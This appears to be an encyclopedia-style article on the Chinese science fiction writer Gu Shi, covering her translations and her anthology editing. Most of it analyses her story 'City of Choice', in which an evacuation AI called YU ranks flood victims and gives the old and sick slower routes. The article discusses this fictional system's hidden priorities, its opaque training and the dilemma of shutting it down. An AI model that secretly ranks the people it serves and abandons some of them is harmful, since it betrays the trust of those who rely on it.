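| 2019 | "Poems and Distant Lands" | Ken Liu | *Current Futures* |
| 2021 | "The Last Save" | Xueting Christine Ni | *Sinopticon* |
| 2022 | "No One at the Wild Dock" | – | *Clarkesworld* |
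| 2022 | "To Procure Jade" | Yilin Wang | *The Way Spring Arrives* |
| 2023 | "Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition" | Emily Jin | *Clarkesworld* |
| 2023 | "The MagiMirror Algorithm" | Florence Taylor | *The Book of Beijing* |
| 2023 | "City of Choice" | Ken Liu | *Climate Action Almanac* |
| 2023 | "Mothership Comes to the Heart of the Ocean" | Ken Liu | *Climate Action Almanac* |

These stories did not appear in English in the order Gu wrote them. "Reflection" and "The Last Save" both date from 2013, and "The Death of Nala", from 2014, appeared in English only in 2024. A reader who dated the stories by their translations would miss most of the change in her writing after 2017.

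"No One at the Wild Dock" follows an AI from childlike curiosity to sentience. Naik, in *“No One at the Wild Dock” by Gu Shi*, found it poignant and praised the gradual change in how the AI deals with people. "To Procure Jade" led its translator to write an essay, "Translation As Retelling", which Big Sky Library, a catalogue of Asian speculative fiction, lists in the same anthology.

Gu's work has also appeared in Italian, Japanese, German and Romanian, according to Writing Chinese. Author Wars' *Gu Shi Bibliography* includes a Spanish title, "Reflejo". For the launch of *The Book of Beijing*, Writing Chinese announced events with Gu and Wen Zhen, another of the book's authors, in Manchester and Leeds in October 2023.

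### Editor and public figure

Gu has since become an editor herself with *The Strange Girl*, a January 2026 anthology of science fiction by Chinese women to which she also contributed. By May it had a Douban rating of 8.5 out of 10. The World of Chinese presents the book as part of her recent work to promote women in the genre.

Shine's *Female authors emerge in Chinese sci-fi and fantasy* reports that she had already told a seminar that it is important to have women in editorial positions. Another woman in the article said that the contents pages of many books were all or mostly male, and that this was not necessarily discrimination, because women were often overlooked. If she is right, editors can do much to correct the imbalance by looking harder for women's work. Women had already gained ground on prize juries, and six of the seven jurors were women when Gu won the Xingyun for best short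 story.

An anthology that admits only women can be reconciled with Gu's earlier view that readers should ignore an author's sex, though it seems to conflict with it. If women write much the same range of fiction as men and are still left out, the selection is at fault, and an editor is well placed to correct it.

The writer Liang Ling, born in 1992, also learned the genre from classics mostly by men. In January 2026 she said that her early female characters had often been defined as somebody's daughter, wife or girlfriend, and that she had deliberately changed this.

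Gu belongs to the China Writers Association, the official national writers' organisation. In March 2026 the association and the China Science Writers Association held an event in Beijing on what Chinese science fiction offers international readers. Gu was one of seven featured writers and joined Liang and the novelist Baoshu on a panel about emerging authors.

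## "City of Choice" and the stories about algorithms

"City of Choice" (择城, 2023) is Gu's story about YU, an AI that guides people out of a flooding city but does not try equally hard to save everyone. The main character is an urban planner who helped design it. Gu wrote the story for an American project that asked its writers for hopeful fiction about climate change.

### A commission for hope

On the Asia Society podcast in April 2022, Gu said that climate change left her "kind of terrified". She thought people in China rarely discussed it because they couldn't really fight it, and had to make small efforts every day without knowing whether these worked. She said that for a science fiction writer, disaster had become the background of the future, and the questions were how individual lives would change and how people would survive. The host added that Gu was working on a novel related to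 cleaning up the oceans.

Gu wrote "City of Choice" as a climate imagination fellow at Arizona State University. Joey Eschrich, managing editor of the university's Center for Science and the Imagination, says in Literary Hub's *On the Urgency of Climate Change, Creating Hope in a Crisis* (2025) that he had worked with her and three other writers, from Mexico, Nigeria and India, since 2021. He gives one date for all four, so Gu may have started a little later. Each writer contributed two pieces of fiction. The editors wanted them to imagine futures in real places where climate action succeeds, without playing down the danger.

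*Beijing Literature*, a general literary magazine, published the Chinese text in July 2023, and severe floods hit Beijing at the end of that month. Sixth Tone's *Why Climate Change Is Missing From China's Sci-Fi Boom* (2023) welcomed the story as a rarity, because Chinese science fiction writers were paying far more attention to AI and the life sciences than to global warming. Gu agrees that China has few such works, and says publishers hardly ever promote a book as climate fiction. She joined discussions of the genre only after finishing her two stories, and knew Western climate fiction mostly from a few films such as *2012*.

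According to Liu, his English translation appeared on 26 October 2023 in *The Climate Action Almanac*, a free online anthology. ASU News' *New book makes a case for climate optimism* (2024) announced a launch event for the following January, which may be why the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Climate Imagination* page dates the anthology to 2024. The MIT Press published a print version, *Climate Imagination*, on 2 December 2025.

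### Ze City

The story takes place several decades from now in Ze City, a Chinese metropolis. The title combines the words for "choose" and "city" and sounds like the city's name. Every summer, seasonal floods cover the roads, squares, parks and lower floors of buildings.

Tushan Jiao, the planner, works on "integrated compounds", apartment blocks where residents can wait out a flood without outside help. According to Strange Horizons, the compounds have their own nurseries, vegetable gardens, power plants and waste treatment. Private cars have emergency floats. Brookins (2024), in *Jake Casella Brookins Reviews The Climate Action Almanac*, found some of these inventions "a bit cartoonish and neoliberal", and singled out the cars. That complaint is reasonable, since a float protects only people who can afford one. The compounds are a more serious idea, because when the streets are under water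 for part of every year, each building needs services that a city normally spreads across a district.

A compound can't help people caught outside it, so the city also needs YU, a navigation system for evacuations. Most accounts call it Da Yu, or "Yu the Great". During a test, Tushan rescues two orphaned girls from a flooding building and raises them with her own daughter. One of the adopted girls later dies of an illness, and the other becomes a politician.

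### How YU chooses

Tushan gets her first evidence from her own escapes. The World of Chinese reports that YU puts speed first when guiding her child but slows down when she is alone, and that it abandons the elderly and the sick. She also learns that YU left the rest of the girls' family to die because it calculated that their odds of survival were lower.

Reviewers disagree about the rule YU follows. Strange Horizons says it goes by the odds of survival. Sixth Tone says that nobody can see how the algorithm reaches its decisions, but that it seems to use people's data to identify "high-value individuals" and get them out first. Brookins describes long-term utilitarian decisions based on each person's statistical profile. A utilitarian judges a choice by the total good it produces, whoever receives it.

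These rules differ morally. Doctors in a disaster sometimes pass over a patient who is almost certain to die, because the same effort would save somebody else. Most people accept this. Moving an engineer ahead of a pensioner because the engineer is more useful implies that the pensioner's life is worth less, which passing over the dying patient does not.

The slower guidance for Tushan when she is alone suggests that YU is doing more than a doctor's triage. A healthy adult ought to be easier to save alone than with a child, so YU would have no obvious reason to be slower if it considered only who could get out of this flood. The difference makes more sense if the child's future carries extra weight. "Odds of survival" may therefore mean the odds of living through many floods to come, which would reconcile Strange Horizons with Brookins. On this reading, YU is also choosing the city's future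 population when it evacuates people.

Even a system that looked only at the current flood could go wrong by favouring the people most likely to survive. Suppose a safe road has room for 1,000 more people, and two groups of 1,000 need it. Of the young group, 950 would survive with the road and 800 without it. Of the old group, 700 would survive with it and 300 without. Giving the road to the young leaves 1,250 people alive, and giving it to the old leaves 1,500. The old are less likely to survive either way, but the road improves their chances much more. A planner who wants to save the most lives has to estimate how much difference help would make to each person's chances, which is harder than estimating the chances themselves.

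Part of the problem is YU's official purpose, which, according to Sixth Tone, is to "reduce casualties and economic losses". The goal of reducing economic losses gives the system a reason to favor people who earn more or cost less to look after, even if nobody told it to abandon the old. The designers may have thought they were only asking it to protect property.

### Whether to switch it off

At the end of the story, Tushan has to decide whether to shut YU down. According to Sixth Tone, she knows that millions of people will die if she does, and she hesitates. If she leaves the system running, far more people will escape the floods, but the old and the sick will keep dying because a public service has ranked them last.

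The best argument for leaving it on is that switching it off may not save any of the people it abandons. Without guidance, everyone would have to find a way out through the same flooded streets, and the old and the sick would probably still do badly. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, which is that it is hard to see what is good about a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

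One reply is that the city owes its residents more than saving as many people as possible. An old woman who dies because the roads were jammed has had terrible luck, but if she dies because the city's system gave her slower directions, the city has used her trust against her. She followed the app because she believed it was meant to save her, and she might have done better by asking a neighbour. A practical objection is that an evacuation system works only while people obey it. Once old people discover that it gives them slower directions, they have good reason to stop, and their families may stop too.

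The dilemma also depends on having only two options. With more time, a city could retrain YU, publish its priorities, or send boats and rescue crews to the people it ranks last. These measures are of little use during a flood, so officials have good reason to examine such a system before they need it.

The simulated settlers in "Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition" could resist compulsory cryosleep because they knew the city's plans. YU gives each resident only a set of directions, so someone sent on a slow route can't easily tell that others were given faster ones.

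### Who is responsible

Tushan's responsibility for YU grows during the story. Eschrich and Finn, in *Imagining a Writer's Toolkit for Hopeful Climate Futures*, say that she inherits the system's master key when her partner and boss retires. They also treat YU's training as important to the plot, because that is when the system learns to value some people and factors above others. This is compatible with Sixth Tone's account of a black box, because designers can choose a system's training material and goals without being able to read the rule it learns.

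Not being able to read the rule is a weak excuse for them. They knew that the system would send people through floods and might have to put some ahead of others, so they should at least have tested it on people of different ages and states of health. The officials who put it into service share the blame if they never asked for such a test.

After Tushan's discovery, even that excuse no longer holds. Anyone who knows what YU does and has the power to stop it decides every flood season to let it continue. Sixth Tone asks whether handing choices to an AI really lets decision-makers escape their ethical responsibility. It doesn't, but it can make the responsibility much harder to trace. The official can blame the planner and the planner can blame the algorithm, which leaves residents with nobody to complain to.

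Gu builds some of this into the family. In Literary Hub, she says that the surviving adopted daughter, by now a politician, passes a difficult problem to Tushan at the end. If that problem is the shutdown, an elected or appointed leader is leaving it to a planner. YU left the daughter's own relatives to die, so she has as strong a personal reason as anyone to want it off, but as a politician she is also answerable for the millions who depend on it.

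Brookins notices the story's scepticism about letting AI make life-altering policy, but is more impressed that Gu leaves open what to sacrifice and who should decide. Strange Horizons calls "City of Choice" the most pessimistic story in the book, though its reviewer finds some morality in how Gu presents human sacrifice as a choice rather than a grim necessity. That seems right, since people who believe they have no choice tend to stop looking for better options.

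Unlike the AI in "No One at the Wild Dock", YU doesn't seem to be sentient. Reviewers describe it as an app or a navigation system. It does harm without malice, because it has a goal and there are too few ways out.

### Tushan and Dan Zhu

The shortage of ways out is a planning problem. Tushan wants to improve the existing city step by step, while a younger rival, Dan Zhu, wants a completely new model of urban development. Sixth Tone mostly sides with Dan Zhu. It compares today's planners and policymakers to frogs in slowly heating water, and says they make small adjustments because radical change might threaten their own power.

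This is a little unfair to Tushan. Millions of people already have homes, jobs and relatives in Ze City, and they need protection next summer. A new kind of city might take decades to build, and its designers would make mistakes that nobody could discover until people had moved in. A planner who improves drainage and adds compounds can at least see what works before doing more of it.

But gradual protection can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Flood control specialists call this the levee effect. Once a wall keeps out ordinary floods, people build more behind it, so the rare flood that comes over the top does far more damage. An evacuation app could do the same by making it seem reasonable to stay. According to Eschrich and Finn, Tushan is strangely reluctant to leave, although the floods are becoming distressingly frequent. Even YU's servers are in a building that a flood could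 easily destroy.

The dilemma over YU results largely from the dilemma over the future of cities, though Sixth Tone treats the two as separate. YU has to rank people only because there isn't enough time or road space to evacuate everyone. Planners had decided how many people would live on low ground, and how many routes would lead off it, long before YU ranked anyone. Dan Zhu could fairly argue that a city that needs YU has already failed, and Tushan could reply that they have to work with the city as it is.

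### The flood-tamer's wife

Yu the Great is the legendary founder of China's first dynasty, the Xia. He ended decades of floods by dredging rivers and cutting channels. In the best-known version, his father, Gun, had tried to hold the water back with dams and failed. Yu succeeded by changing the method, so the legend gives some support to Dan Zhu. Dan Zhu's name seems to come from the same legends, in which the emperor Yao passes over his son Danzhu for the throne.

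Yu was so devoted to controlling the floods that he passed his own home three times without going in. His wife and baby were inside, though people usually tell the story as one about public duty. Her entry in the Han dynasty *Biographies of Exemplary Women*, *啟母塗山* on the Chinese Text Project, identifies her as the eldest daughter of the Tushan clan and the mother of Qi. She brought up the crying child alone while Yu was away. The author praises her for teaching Qi so well that he could inherit his father's throne and preserve his achievements.

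The entry is about how she educated an heir. Gu wanted to know how a woman alone with a child had survived the great floods at all. She made the wife her protagonist and gave her a profession, so Tushan takes over some of Yu's work as well as caring for the children. Gu gives Yu's name to the evacuation system. It is a good name for a system that should serve people impartially, because the hero wouldn't stop even for his own family. But YU has favourites, which Tushan discovers partly by travelling with her child.

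Gu also used legend in her second story for the anthology, "Mothership Comes to the Heart of the Ocean", which is about a young girl and a flexible floating city. Its protagonists are based on Xiao Ming and Zhu Guang, two goddesses in the ancient *Classic of Mountains and Seas* who light up the marshes for hundreds of *li* around (a *li* is now half a kilometre). They take up only fifteen Chinese characters in the classic. Brookins found the story mildly utopian and less interesting than "City of Choice".

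### What Gu has said

Gu told Literary Hub that before she started, she hadn't fully realised how hard it would be to write hopeful climate fiction. She looked into it afterwards and concluded that most science fiction begins with a crisis, whether a natural disaster or a catastrophe involving AI. Urban planning forecasts, by contrast, are often what she called "overly optimistic, idealistic, and hopeful blueprints", and she tried to write somewhere between the two.

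"Mothership" is closer to the blueprint and "City of Choice" to the crisis, so she may have found her middle way more in the two stories together than in either alone. "City of Choice" does partly combine blueprint and crisis, since a planner might put its compounds and floating cars in a brochure but would leave out YU's treatment of the old.

Her remark about AI catastrophes describes how science fiction writers begin their plots, and neither it nor Tushan's discovery about YU is a prediction. In the same conversation, Gu summarised "City of Choice" as the story of a mother who repeatedly escapes crises with her three children, "aided by artificial intelligence". She didn't mention that the AI abandons anyone. She was helping to promote a book of hopeful futures and may not have wanted to spoil the plot, but YU does save people, including her heroine, and her summary also suggests that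 she doesn't see it simply as a villain.

She came closest to stating her own view when she explained what hope meant to her. She said the world could become worse than it has ever been, but people can still do what is within their power and "uphold fairness when making tough decisions". In 2022, she had thought that not knowing whether daily efforts worked was one reason people avoided the subject. By 2025, she defined hope as carrying on with those efforts. Her insistence on fairness counts against YU's ranking, but it doesn't settle whether she would accept millions of deaths to end it.

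At the Beijing event for science fiction writers in March 2026, Gu asked whether humanity should face climate change together or "give power to those who are more likely to survive the subsequent disasters". Her question goes further than the evacuation app YU, which determines who gets out of a flood. She was asking who should be in charge afterwards, and a government could get that wrong without using any AI.
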